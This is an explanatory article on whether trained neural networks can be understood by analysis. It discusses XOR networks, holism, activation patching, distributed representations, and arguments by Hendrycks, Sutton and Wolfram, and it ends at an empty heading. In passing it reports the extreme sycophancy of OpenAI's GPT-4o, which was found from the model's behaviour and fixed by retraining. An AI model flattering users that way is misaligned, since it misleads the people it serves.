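# Whether Trained Neural Networks Can Be Explained by Analysis

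## What a trained network is and what would count as explaining it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple calculating units. Most programs that recognise faces, translate between languages or answer questions in a chat window use one. Engineers choose the network's general layout, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers inside it, of which a large network has billions. Nobody writes out the steps it follows to reach an answer. Anyone with a copy of the network can read its numbers, but people disagree about whether reading them can show how the network works. Some hold that the computation is spread so thoroughly across the network that no part has a function anyone could state. Others point to networks that researchers have analysed and explained.

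### From one neuron to a language model

The calculating unit is called a neuron, after a loose resemblance to brain cells. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. Inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 give a sum of 0.87. The neuron then passes this sum through a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. The simplest choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The result, here still 0.87, is the neuron's activation. Activations depend on the input, but the weights and biases are the same for every input.

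Neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron takes the activations of the previous layer as input. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The bend in ReLU makes stacking layers worthwhile, because without it any number of layers would reduce to one weighted sum.

Training usually starts from random weights. The network receives an example whose right answer the engineers already know, and a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from that answer. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process over a great many examples. When it stops, the weights stay fixed, and the result is a trained network. Training adjusts the weights only to lower the loss, so nothing in the procedure favours a method that a person could follow.

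The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Attention heads, which move information from one token's list to another's, then alternate with feed-forward layers, which are made of ordinary neurons and process each token separately (Rose-Hulman course slides, 2025). Each part adds its result to the token's list, and the model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

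### A network that fits on one line

Exclusive-or is the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron of the simplest kind cannot do it. Such a neuron can only draw a straight line through the possible inputs, and no straight line puts (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

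y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

| x1, x2 | First neuron | Second neuron | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The design comes from another textbook, by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, and Jurafsky and Martin use it to show what a hidden layer is for. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same pair of hidden activations, and after that merger a straight line can do the rest. (A person picked these weights. Training would have to find its own.)

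One neuron counts the inputs that are on, and the other responds only when both are. Neither computes exclusive-or alone, yet the whole network can be explained in one sentence: it counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are. A network can therefore be easy to explain even when no single part does the job, which is easy to forget when the network has a billion weights.

### What people want explained

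Some people want to know why adjusting a network's parameters to reduce a loss produces a network that generalises beyond its training examples. The flexibility of networks can't be the whole answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks trained on randomised data may memorise it but never learn to generalise. Part of the answer must therefore lie in the regularities of the data.

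Other people want to know the steps by which the trained network gets from input to output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, phrase this question as "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the answer in the network's weights and activations.

Someone whose loan application was rejected by a bank's system wants to know why it gave that one output. Some tools mark the features of the input that weighed most, and others work out what change to the input would have reversed the decision. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook grant that these tools are useful but argue that explaining single cases, however many, doesn't explain how the system works. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone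 sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classes the apple as a phone. Marking the label as the influential region doesn't explain why the word outweighs the fruit. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons sensitive to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and to expect.

The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis help separate these requests. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level how it solves it, and the implementation level how physical parts carry out the solution. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with bird flight. Aerodynamics belongs to the computational level, patterns of flapping and soaring to the algorithmic level, and muscles, bones and feathers to the implementation level. For the small network above,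 the problem is to report whether the inputs differ, the algorithm is to count and subtract two, and the implementation is the handful of numbers in the formula.

The request for a method belongs at the algorithmic level. So does the request to explain a single output, since anyone who has the algorithm can step through it for that case. The question of why training succeeds fits the levels less well, because it concerns how the network came about. It is closest to the computational level, where explanations appeal to the training objective. Such explanations can account for a good deal of a network's behavior without examining its internals. For example, a model trained to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is common text. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it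 was 29, a rarer number in ordinary writing.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that people already know essentially everything about a network at the implementation level. The dispute is about the algorithm. But Ku and colleagues warn that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Mixing levels can also create disagreements with little substance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), for example, attributes much of the confusion over whether different networks learn the same solution to comparisons that mixed levels.

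### Holism and its alternative

Holism, in this debate, is the claim that a network's behaviour depends on all its parts together, so no one can state the role of any part by itself. The best-known alternative comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), which describes a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that inferring the whole from the parts is not trivial. Faced with such a system, "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist". The position with neural networks is roughly the same. The weights determine everything a network does, but people dispute whether anyone can understand the network from its weights.

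Simon's solution was the nearly decomposable system, which he illustrated with a building. The outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the temperature is even within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run affects them only through its overall temperature. To describe the long run, an observer therefore needs only one thermometer per room and can leave out the cubicles.

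He conceded that such systems are "vanishingly few" among all the systems one could imagine, but argued that they are common in nature because things built from stable subassemblies have time to evolve. For example, two watchmakers might build watches with a thousand parts, with a 1% chance of being interrupted each time they add a part. The one who has to start again after every interruption would take about four thousand times as long per watch as the one who builds in stable units of ten.

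This argument probably doesn't carry over to training. Gradient descent adjusts every weight at each step rather than assembling finished units, and a tangled arrangement is as good as a tidy one if both lower the loss equally. We should therefore look for near-decomposability in a trained network rather than assume it. Simon also considered the case where it is missing, and wrote that important systems without a hierarchy of parts may "escape our observation and our understanding".

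Holism comes in degrees. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes a continuum from aggregates, which can be fully separated into parts, to integrated systems, which can't be separated at all. How far a network can be separated also depends on what counts as a part. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but a network may store more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. Bereska and Gavves (2024) discuss this arrangement, called superposition, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. In such a network, failing to find a role for each neuron would be little evidence on whether the network has parts of some other kind. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study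 organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the only real level, and choose among them by what they want to predict or change.

### What a good explanation has to do

An explanation of a network's method should be faithful, meaning that it matches what happens inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate this from the weaker requirement that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. For example, one explanation of the exclusive-or network is that its first neuron checks whether at least one input is on, its second checks whether both are, and the output is "at least one but not both". This explanation and the one in which the first neuron counts both fit all four rows of the table, so the outputs alone can't show which is faithful.

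A good explanation should also be shorter than the thing it explains. A printout of every weight is accurate but doesn't help its reader understand the network. Simon shortens the description of a grid of 64 letters to 35 symbols by naming the blocks that repeat. A structure with no repetition or pattern has no description simpler than itself, so no amount of analysis could explain a network like that. Brevity isn't enough, though. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. For exclusive-or, the saving is close to nil because the table has only four rows. For larger networks, we need a way to measure the saving, and one proposal, surprise accounting, does so in bits.

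The last requirement is that the explanation let people predict new cases. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. The discovery about CLIP's neurons meets this requirement well, because people can use it to anticipate trouble from labels that have not yet been tried.

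### Ablation and activation patching

Testing for faithfulness means changing something inside the network and watching the output. The crudest way is ablation, which removes a part by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. With the second neuron set to zero, the exclusive-or network returns 0, 1, 1 and 2, so that neuron matters only when both inputs are on. With the first neuron set to zero and both inputs on, the output is −2. This second result is somewhat suspect because no real input leaves the first neuron at 0 while the second is at 1, so the experiment puts the network in a state it never otherwise enters. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing the models that score other models' answers, gives the same warning about zero ablation in general.

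Activation patching is more precise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) lays out the procedure as three runs. The clean run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose answer is Paris. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with one component's activation copied over from the Eiffel Tower run. If Paris becomes more likely, that component carries something about which landmark the prompt named. Everything the prompts share, such as the language and the fact that a place name comes next, stays constant. Ablation can't separate these things. Researchers often report the share of the performance that the patch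 restores, in a form that *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses to study how language models count letters:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Patching can settle the argument about the exclusive-or network. We run the network on (1,1) but give the first neuron its activation from (0,1). If that neuron registers "at least one input is on", the output should stay at 0, because this is true of both inputs. If it counts the inputs that are on, the count falls from 2 to 1 and the output should fall from 0 to −1. The output is −1, so the counting account is the faithful one. The same example shows that patching scores need careful interpretation. With (0,1) as the clean input and (1,1) as the corrupted one, patching the first neuron restores −100% of the performance, patching the second restores 200%, and only patching both gives the right answer.

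The direction of copying matters too. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which parts are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which parts are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a part C that responds only when A and B both do. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, whereas corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough, and corrupting A alone does no visible harm. Language models contain arrangements of this second kind, in which a backup attention head takes over when an experimenter disables the usual one. In one study the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so a simple ablation would have shown less than a third of the disabled part's normal contribution.

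Even after careful interventions, more than one explanation can fit the results. Suppose we read the exclusive-or network's output only as yes or no, counting anything above one half as yes. Then −1 and 0 both count as no, and the "at least one but not both" account passes the test it has just failed, along with every other swap of activations between inputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same thing on a larger scale in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on exclusive-or and searched it exhaustively for circuits, meaning subsets of the parts and connections that can perform the task by themselves. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 logic-gate interpretations per circuit. This is a problem for anyone who expects a single true explanation. It supports holism less than it might seem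 to, because holists say that the parts have no role anyone can state, and here many different roles fit them. Méloux and colleagues leave open the pragmatic option of giving up on uniqueness and judging explanations by whether they help people predict the network's behavior or change it.

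## The case that networks are holistic, and the replies

The idea that a network's knowledge is spread throughout it is decades older than large language models. It comes from psychologists and philosophers who used small networks as models of the mind. More recent arguments appeal to the size of modern networks, or to the way scientists deal with weather and other complex systems. People often conflate these arguments. But showing that analysis is hard doesn't show that it is impossible, and an argument against describing a network neuron by neuron doesn't rule out other descriptions.

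### Knowledge without a location

The simplest way for a network to represent things is to give each thing its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns for many items. A pattern that isn't active doesn't exist anywhere in the network. The weights let the network recreate it, but every weight helps recreate many patterns, so nobody can point to where a particular memory is.

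There are good reasons to expect this arrangement in trained networks. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights that lead out of the neurons active for chimpanzees. Gorillas have a similar pattern, so the network also becomes more likely to output that gorillas like onions. If later examples show that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further weight changes link liking onions to the part of the pattern that distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes. If each animal had its own single neuron, neither the generalization to gorillas nor the later narrowing would happen automatically.

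Distribution can also make a network more accurate. Imagine that each neuron responds to any point inside its own circular zone, and that the zones overlap. The set of active neurons then encodes where a point is, and the set changes whenever the point crosses the edge of a zone. For n zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions, Hinton and colleagues derive

accuracy ∝ n · r^(k−1)

Larger zones therefore locate the point more accurately. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2^5, or 32, as long as only a few points are present at once. The neurons together provide more information about the point even though each one provides less, so someone who examined such a network one neuron at a time would learn very little.

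Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built a philosophical argument on this. Their target was everyday psychology, which explains what people do by their beliefs and desires and treats beliefs as separate states. In their example, Inspector Clouseau infers that the butler is lying when he says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough to support the inference, but common sense holds that there is a fact about which one he used.

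The three trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden neurons and one output, which makes 73 weights and biases, to judge 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of memory model, a researcher could find the added statement by comparing the two versions. Here the differences were many and widespread, and no part of the second network corresponded to the extra statement. Their argument goes roughly like this:

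1. Everyday psychology needs each belief to be a separate state, able to cause something while other beliefs stay idle.
2. In networks like these, each weight carries information about many statements, and the information about each statement lies scattered across many weights.
3. So it makes no sense to ask whether one stored statement, rather than another, helped to produce an answer.
4. If human memory works in this way, there are no beliefs of the kind that everyday psychology describes.

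They defended only this conditional claim and took no position on whether human memory works this way. The third step, which comes close to holism, is the important one for anyone who wants to explain a network.

This argument is also weaker than it looks. Ramsey and colleagues admitted they had no argument that "even comes close to demonstrating" that a hidden, separable encoding was impossible. They also admitted that finding one would seriously undermine their case, but thought critics had to show that one was likely.

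Their list of statements suggests another possibility, because all 17 follow a single rule. Each input consists of eight digits for the animal and eight for the property. Fur, for example, is 00001111 and scales are 00110000. A statement about dogs or cats is true if the property's code contains at least four 1s, and a statement about fish is true if it contains fewer than four. The rule also gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set and which the first network judged correctly. The rule is exclusive-or again, with "the animal is a fish" and "the code has at least four 1s" as its two inputs.

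The fit doesn't show that the network used this rule. But a network that did use it would have no place where it stored "Dogs have fur", just as the exclusive-or network has no place where it stores the row (0,1). Asking which stored statement caused the answer would make no sense, but the network would still be easy to explain.

Critics at the time looked for the missing structure in activations. When the input is "Dogs have fur", the four hidden neurons take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), a point in a four-dimensional space that could count as the network's encoding of the statement. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last for years, whereas the pattern exists only while the statement is the input. Their critics then suggested that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions can't act separately, but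 Clouseau's two beliefs can. Both answers are reasonable if the subject is belief, but they matter less for explaining how the network gets from input to output, because it does so only while the activations exist.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a different test, which Stich describes and rejects in *Do True Believers Exist?*. On Clark's view, a belief causes an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Clark's test doesn't require a separate physical state for each belief. Stich objects that Clouseau might have used the train belief but would have fallen back on the hotel belief without it. The train belief would then fail the test even though Clouseau had used it.

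Backup attention heads cause the same problem in language models. But researchers can see which head was active on the ordinary run, and can disable both heads to check. So Stich's objection gives good reason not to rely on a single ablation, but little reason to think the question has no answer.

### What cluster analysis found in NETtalk

The best early evidence that activations can have a structure that single weights lack came from NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to turn spelling into sounds (*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, 1987). It takes in seven letters at a time and gives the sound of the middle one. It has 203 inputs, 80 hidden neurons, 26 outputs and 18,629 weights. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's transcribed speech, it got 95% of the sounds right. Without more training, it got 78% right on a further 439 words from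 the same child.

NETtalk fits the holist's description well. No single neuron or connection was essential. Randomly changing every weight by up to 0.5 did little harm, although the weights averaged only about 0.8 in size. Networks that performed equally well could differ completely in their weights and in what their individual neurons responded to.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg then applied hierarchical clustering, a statistical method that builds a tree by grouping the most similar patterns, then grouping those groups. They found that the different networks represented the correspondences between letters and sounds in similar ways. Ramsey and colleagues claimed that networks storing the same information have no features in common that a theory of networks could describe. NETtalk is a counterexample to at least the general form of this claim.

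A closer study, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, found that the hidden patterns divided mainly into vowels and consonants. The vowels were arranged further by height and place of articulation, which describe how the mouth forms them. Clustering alone shows only that the activations have this structure, and showing that the network uses it requires an intervention. But NETtalk's mistakes fit the same structure, with vowels replacing other vowels with similar articulation, which is some evidence that the network used it.

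The early theorists of distributed representation would not have found this very surprising. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposes something that sounds holistic, that intuitive processing has no complete, formal and precise description in terms of the concepts people consciously use for a task. In one network that formed the past tense of verbs, for instance, the word "go" was a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". But Smolensky also held that exact descriptions exist at the level of individual neurons and approximate ones at the level of concepts, and he compared the two levels to quantum and classical mechanics. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes a similar comparison in reply to Ramsey and colleagues. It argues that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our everyday category of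 middle-sized objects, but that this doesn't mean there are no tables or chairs.

Hinton and colleagues saw distributed representations as one way of implementing schemes in which each fact has its own place, not as an alternative to them. They also expected a network to have separate modules for very different kinds of information, with the patterns spread out inside each module, an arrangement they called "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

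So the argument from distribution succeeds against descriptions that assign each item its own neuron or weight, but not against descriptions in terms of patterns or modules. Researchers have to examine a given network to find out whether it has patterns or modules that a person can understand.

### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

In a 2018 interview, Geoffrey Hinton discussed a network that decides whether an image contains a pedestrian. He said that if there were "any simple rules" for doing this, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and a co-author quote this remark in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) and add an argument based on size.

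Hendrycks and his co-author argue that an explanation of a large model short enough for a person to grasp will miss much of what matters. The weights of today's most advanced models take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can work with should ideally fit in short-term memory, which they take to mean less than a kilobyte, or around a paragraph. It would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model, and if that were possible, they say, perhaps nobody needed so large a model. A summary can cover the main features, but it leaves out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of the model's complexity exists to handle those cases, and they are often where the risks arise.

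Hinton's remark is decent evidence against rules that are both short and easy to think of, since programmers would probably have found them. It is weaker evidence against short rules in general, because a short method can still take people a long time to discover. Mateusz, Charbel and Lucius published a debate on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In it, Lucius, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, gives the example of the fast Fourier transform, a quick procedure for splitting a signal into its frequencies that nobody knew for most of history. He expects researchers to find such unfamiliar algorithms inside language models.

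He also argues that a description shorter than the weights must exist. Suppose someone fitted a polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, as many as GPT-3 has parameters, to text from the internet. It would match its training data and do terribly on anything new. Such a polynomial is in effect a lookup table, and no description of it is much shorter than the list of coefficients. GPT-3 does well on text it has never seen, so the function it computes must be simpler than its size suggests.

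Part of the reason, according to Lucius, is that many different settings of a network's weights compute the same thing. If the settings that fit the data perfectly form a line in the space of possible weights, instead of a single point, the network counts as having one parameter fewer, and if they form a plane, two fewer. He says training tends to end up at settings where a great many parameters drop out this way. Storing the weights imprecisely saves space too. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated from their tests of damaged networks that each weight in NETtalk needed only about 4 bits, which puts the whole network at around 9 kilobytes.

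However, an explanation that is shorter than the weights can still be long. If the weights take up a terabyte, an explanation a thousand times shorter is still a gigabyte, or about a million paragraphs. Hendrycks and his co-author are almost certainly right that nobody will explain a frontier model in a single paragraph.

The argument's weak point is its requirement that the explanation fit in a paragraph. DECtalk, a commercial speech program from the time of NETtalk, used pronunciation rules together with a table of about a million bits for common and irregular words. A full account of the program is long because the table is long, but it isn't hard to understand. The program looks each word up in the table and applies the rules if the word isn't there. Edge cases like "have", which doesn't rhyme with "gave" or "brave", can go in the table, so an explanation loses them only if it leaves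 the table out.

Lucius thinks language models are partly like this. The name of Tom Cruise's mother can't be derived from other facts, so a model has to store it, and an explanation can treat such facts as a database. The explanation still has to cover how the model determines when to look something up, and he admits that this is the difficult part and that nobody understands it yet.

Charbel, who argues against him in the debate, doubts that the separation will be so clean. Strong chess players memorise many endgames, and a chess program may do the same, in which case what it has memorised would have no short description. He thinks everyday concepts are even harder to describe, since any definition of a human being, such as "a featherless biped", has counterexamples. He also mentions a well-known study of how the language model GPT-2 decides whether to continue a sentence with "John" or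 "Mary". The researchers' account of that one choice was huge, and it still didn't explain all of the model's performance. Lucius replies that they had divided the model into the wrong parts.

The size of a network can't settle this disagreement. If the network stores its exceptions in something like a table, people can read them one at a time, and the explanation is merely long. If the exceptions are so mixed into the network's method that each one changes how the others are handled, they can't be separated this way, and a long explanation might not help anyone. The argument from size does rule out a complete explanation that fits in a paragraph, and it gives good reason to expect that any complete explanation would take a great deal of work. It also counts against some researchers' habit of giving a neuron or circuit a one-line label and ignoring the cases that don't fit.

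### Weather, parking spaces and tacit knowledge

Hendrycks and his co-author also class neural networks as complex systems, which have huge numbers of components joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists don't usually explain such systems from the smallest parts upwards. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain what a person does by adding up the contribution of every neuron. People can't explain themselves that way either. A driver who has just chosen one parking space over the one next to it often can't say why. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up this tacit knowledge in the phrase "we know more than we can tell". Hendrycks and his co-author argue that if people can't set out their own reasoning step by step, it is ambitious to expect them to do so for a model of similar complexity.

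The authors conclude that researchers should work from the top down. They recommend representation engineering, which takes patterns of activity across many neurons as its basic units. Researchers identify the pattern that goes with some characteristic, such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it. As support, the authors point out that removing entire layers often leaves a model's overall behaviour much the same.

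This is far from holism. If strengthening a pattern makes a model more honest, then that pattern is a part of the model with a stated role. It is also close to what many mechanistic researchers mean by a feature. The disagreement is mostly about whether to also ask how the network computes the pattern and how it then uses it.

The weather comparison supports the same conclusion. Forecasters work with the pressure, temperature and wind in each region and the laws that connect them, and ignore single molecules. They are still studying parts and how they interact, but have chosen larger parts, as Simon's observer does by using one thermometer per room.

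The fact that models survive the loss of whole layers is also weaker evidence for holism than it seems, because a network with spare capacity would survive whether or not its parts had roles that people could state. An airliner can fly with one engine shut down, even though each engine has a particular function.

In the debate with Charbel, Lucius gives an example of how much the choice of parts can matter. An analyst with a complete record of the transistors switching on and off inside a laptop would learn little by asking whether a certain transistor belongs to the web browser, because at that level everything seems to interact with everything else. But if the analyst can translate the record back into something like program code, the browser, the operating system and the other programs turn out to run side by side with little interaction. This higher-level description can be exact, unlike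 the approximate ones used in weather forecasting. Nobody knows yet how far trained networks resemble a laptop in this respect.

The driver's tacit knowledge shows only that people can't report their own method. An outsider with enough access might still work it out, and researchers have extraordinary access to neural networks. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that because networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand.

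"Built ourselves" is less convincing than "closed" and "deterministic", since training sets the weights, and the weights are what people can't follow. Because a network is closed and deterministic, researchers can run the same input twice, record every activation and change any one of them to see what happens. Psychologists can't do this with a driver, nor can meteorologists do it with the weather.

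Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, complains that people tend to treat interpretability as either trivial or impossible, when it might just be very hard. He suspects that reverse engineering any interesting network is harder than reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, with no prior knowledge of it. Cells are also hard to understand, but nobody takes that as proof that biology is impossible. He plans to understand small parts of a network rigorously and then extend that understanding to larger parts.

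Looking at weights can be discouraging, but one of Olah's examples shows that weights that mean nothing in isolation can be readable in context. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, one neuron responds to dog heads facing right and another to a dog's head joined to its neck. The weights between them are a small grid of numbers. The grid makes sense to someone who knows what the two neurons respond to, because the first neuron excites the second when the head is where it should be, to the right of the neck. Olah acknowledges that the main obstacle is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because of superposition. Until researchers can untangle this, he says, a network might always do something that nobody expected.

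Potts also concedes that, as of August 2025, he could not point to a case in which interpretability had clearly made AI safer. He writes that he would have been convinced if it had played a meaningful part in dealing with the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Instead, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. Hendrycks and his co-author put more weight on the field's record, and list several methods that failed when researchers tested them. A poor record is a fair reason to spend less on this research, as they recommend, and it is evidence of how hard the task is and how good the present methods are. But it does not show that the task is impossible, because a young field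 could have much the same record.

### Sutton on the contents of minds

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a bolder claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. This is one of the lessons he draws from the history of AI. In his account, researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a system, and a general method that relies on more computing power, through search or learning, has eventually overtaken it.

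If "irredeemably" is meant literally, Sutton's claim would make the search for an understandable method hopeless, which the arguments from distribution and size do not. But his evidence is about building systems. It shows that what people could write down in advance worked less well than what machines learned. People may still be able to understand what a machine has learned, just as many students can follow a proof they could never have come up with. Sutton's advice is also against seeking simple ways of thinking, which doesn't rule out a long explanation in many parts. And the contents of a network trained on one narrow task may be much simpler than a mind's.

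Some people use Sutton's lesson to argue against interpretability research. They think scale will overtake any improvement that comes from studying a model's insides, as it has overtaken other products of human ingenuity. Potts replies with the history of how transformers track word order. An early scheme marked each token with its absolute position in the text. Researchers studied what models had learned under that scheme, saw its limits and designed others, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. Scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough. The example shows that studying a model and scaling it up can go together. But Potts counts this work as interpretability only in a broad sense, and nobody had to trace a full algorithm, so it is little evidence about whether a large network's method can be understood.

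Showing that a network's contents are irredeemably complex requires a proof that no shorter or clearer account of its computation exists. The history of AI can't provide that proof, but the theory of computation has results of roughly this kind, including some about processes whose outcome nobody can learn faster than by running them.

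## What the theory of computation says about the limits of analysis

A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its outcome is to run it. Adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 is reducible, because multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result gives the same total, 500,500. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram (2024) argues that trained networks get their power from irreducible computation, and that we therefore shouldn't expect a general account of how they work.

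### Wolfram's minimal models

Wolfram's evidence comes from systems that are much simpler than neural networks but can still be trained, including cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells with a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. With three colours there are 27 combinations, so the rule is a list of 27 outcomes. Wolfram wanted a pattern that starts from a single cell and dies out after exactly 40 steps. He began with a rule that does nothing, changed one outcome at a time at random, and threw away any change that moved the pattern's lifetime further from 40. He eventually found rules that worked.

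Wolfram then built rule arrays, in which each cell at each step follows one of two rules. The choice of rule for each cell and step corresponds to a network's weights. He used the same trial and error to find arrays whose patterns lasted exactly 50 steps and arrays that computed logical functions. After 50,000 changes, he also found an array that approximated a numerical function he had first trained an ordinary neural network to compute.

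These systems are small enough for Wolfram to draw everything that happens inside them, and the drawings mostly look disordered. Different runs reached the goal in different ways, and few of the solutions contained anything an engineer would recognise as a mechanism. The 50-step problem can be solved easily by putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place, but random changes usually miss this solution. Wolfram also designed a readable array for a logical function by hand, but it was considerably larger than the ones found by trial and error.

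Wolfram concludes that training selects pieces of complicated behaviour that happen to give the right outputs, rather than constructing mechanisms. The supply of such pieces is vast because even very simple programs can behave in complicated ways. He compares this to building a wall from stones that were lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those were the stones. In the same way, people can trace every step of a trained system and see that it works, but there will be no higher-level account of why.

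Wolfram allows that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, which are aspects of its behaviour that people can predict without following every step. For example, simple laws describe a gas as a whole, even though its molecules move in very complicated ways. Machine learning has regularities of this kind too, such as the smooth curves that the loss often follows during training. But Wolfram doubts whether any of these pockets will explain how a network processes information, or anything else people care about.

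### Irreducible and inexplicable

Wolfram writes that his trained systems use "what we can expect to be computationally irreducible processes", but he doesn't prove that they are irreducible. His expectation rests largely on how complicated the pictures look, and appearance is a poor guide to irreducibility, as the cluster analysis of NETtalk showed.

Some of Wolfram's own results are also simpler than his conclusion suggests. A few of the 50-step solutions were simple. When he started from a uniform array and always made the single change that helped most, he reached a target lifetime in a way he calls very "mechanical". That method is closer to gradient descent than random changes are, although it got stuck when he tried it on the numerical function. How easy a solution is to understand seems to depend on the task and the search method.

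Trained networks might still be explainable even if they contain a lot of irreducible computation, because explaining a method doesn't require a faster way to get its result. For example, anyone with a cellular automaton's list of 27 outcomes knows exactly how every cell gets its colour, even if the only way to learn the colours in row 1,000 is to work out all the rows before it.

Irreducibility matters more for claims about many inputs at once. Someone who wants to know whether a network ever gives a dangerous answer can't try every input, and without a shortcut may never find out. Wolfram thinks a system has to give up some of its computational power if people are to vouch for it in advance. This is a decent reason to doubt that analysis will provide guarantees that cover every input, but a much weaker reason to doubt that analysis can find the method a network uses.

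The pieces of irreducible computation that Wolfram compares to stones in a wall may also be small. He says that larger pieces are harder to fit into something that training builds up step by step. If a network consists of many small pieces, an analyst could perhaps treat each one as a table of inputs and outputs, and explain how the network combines them.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

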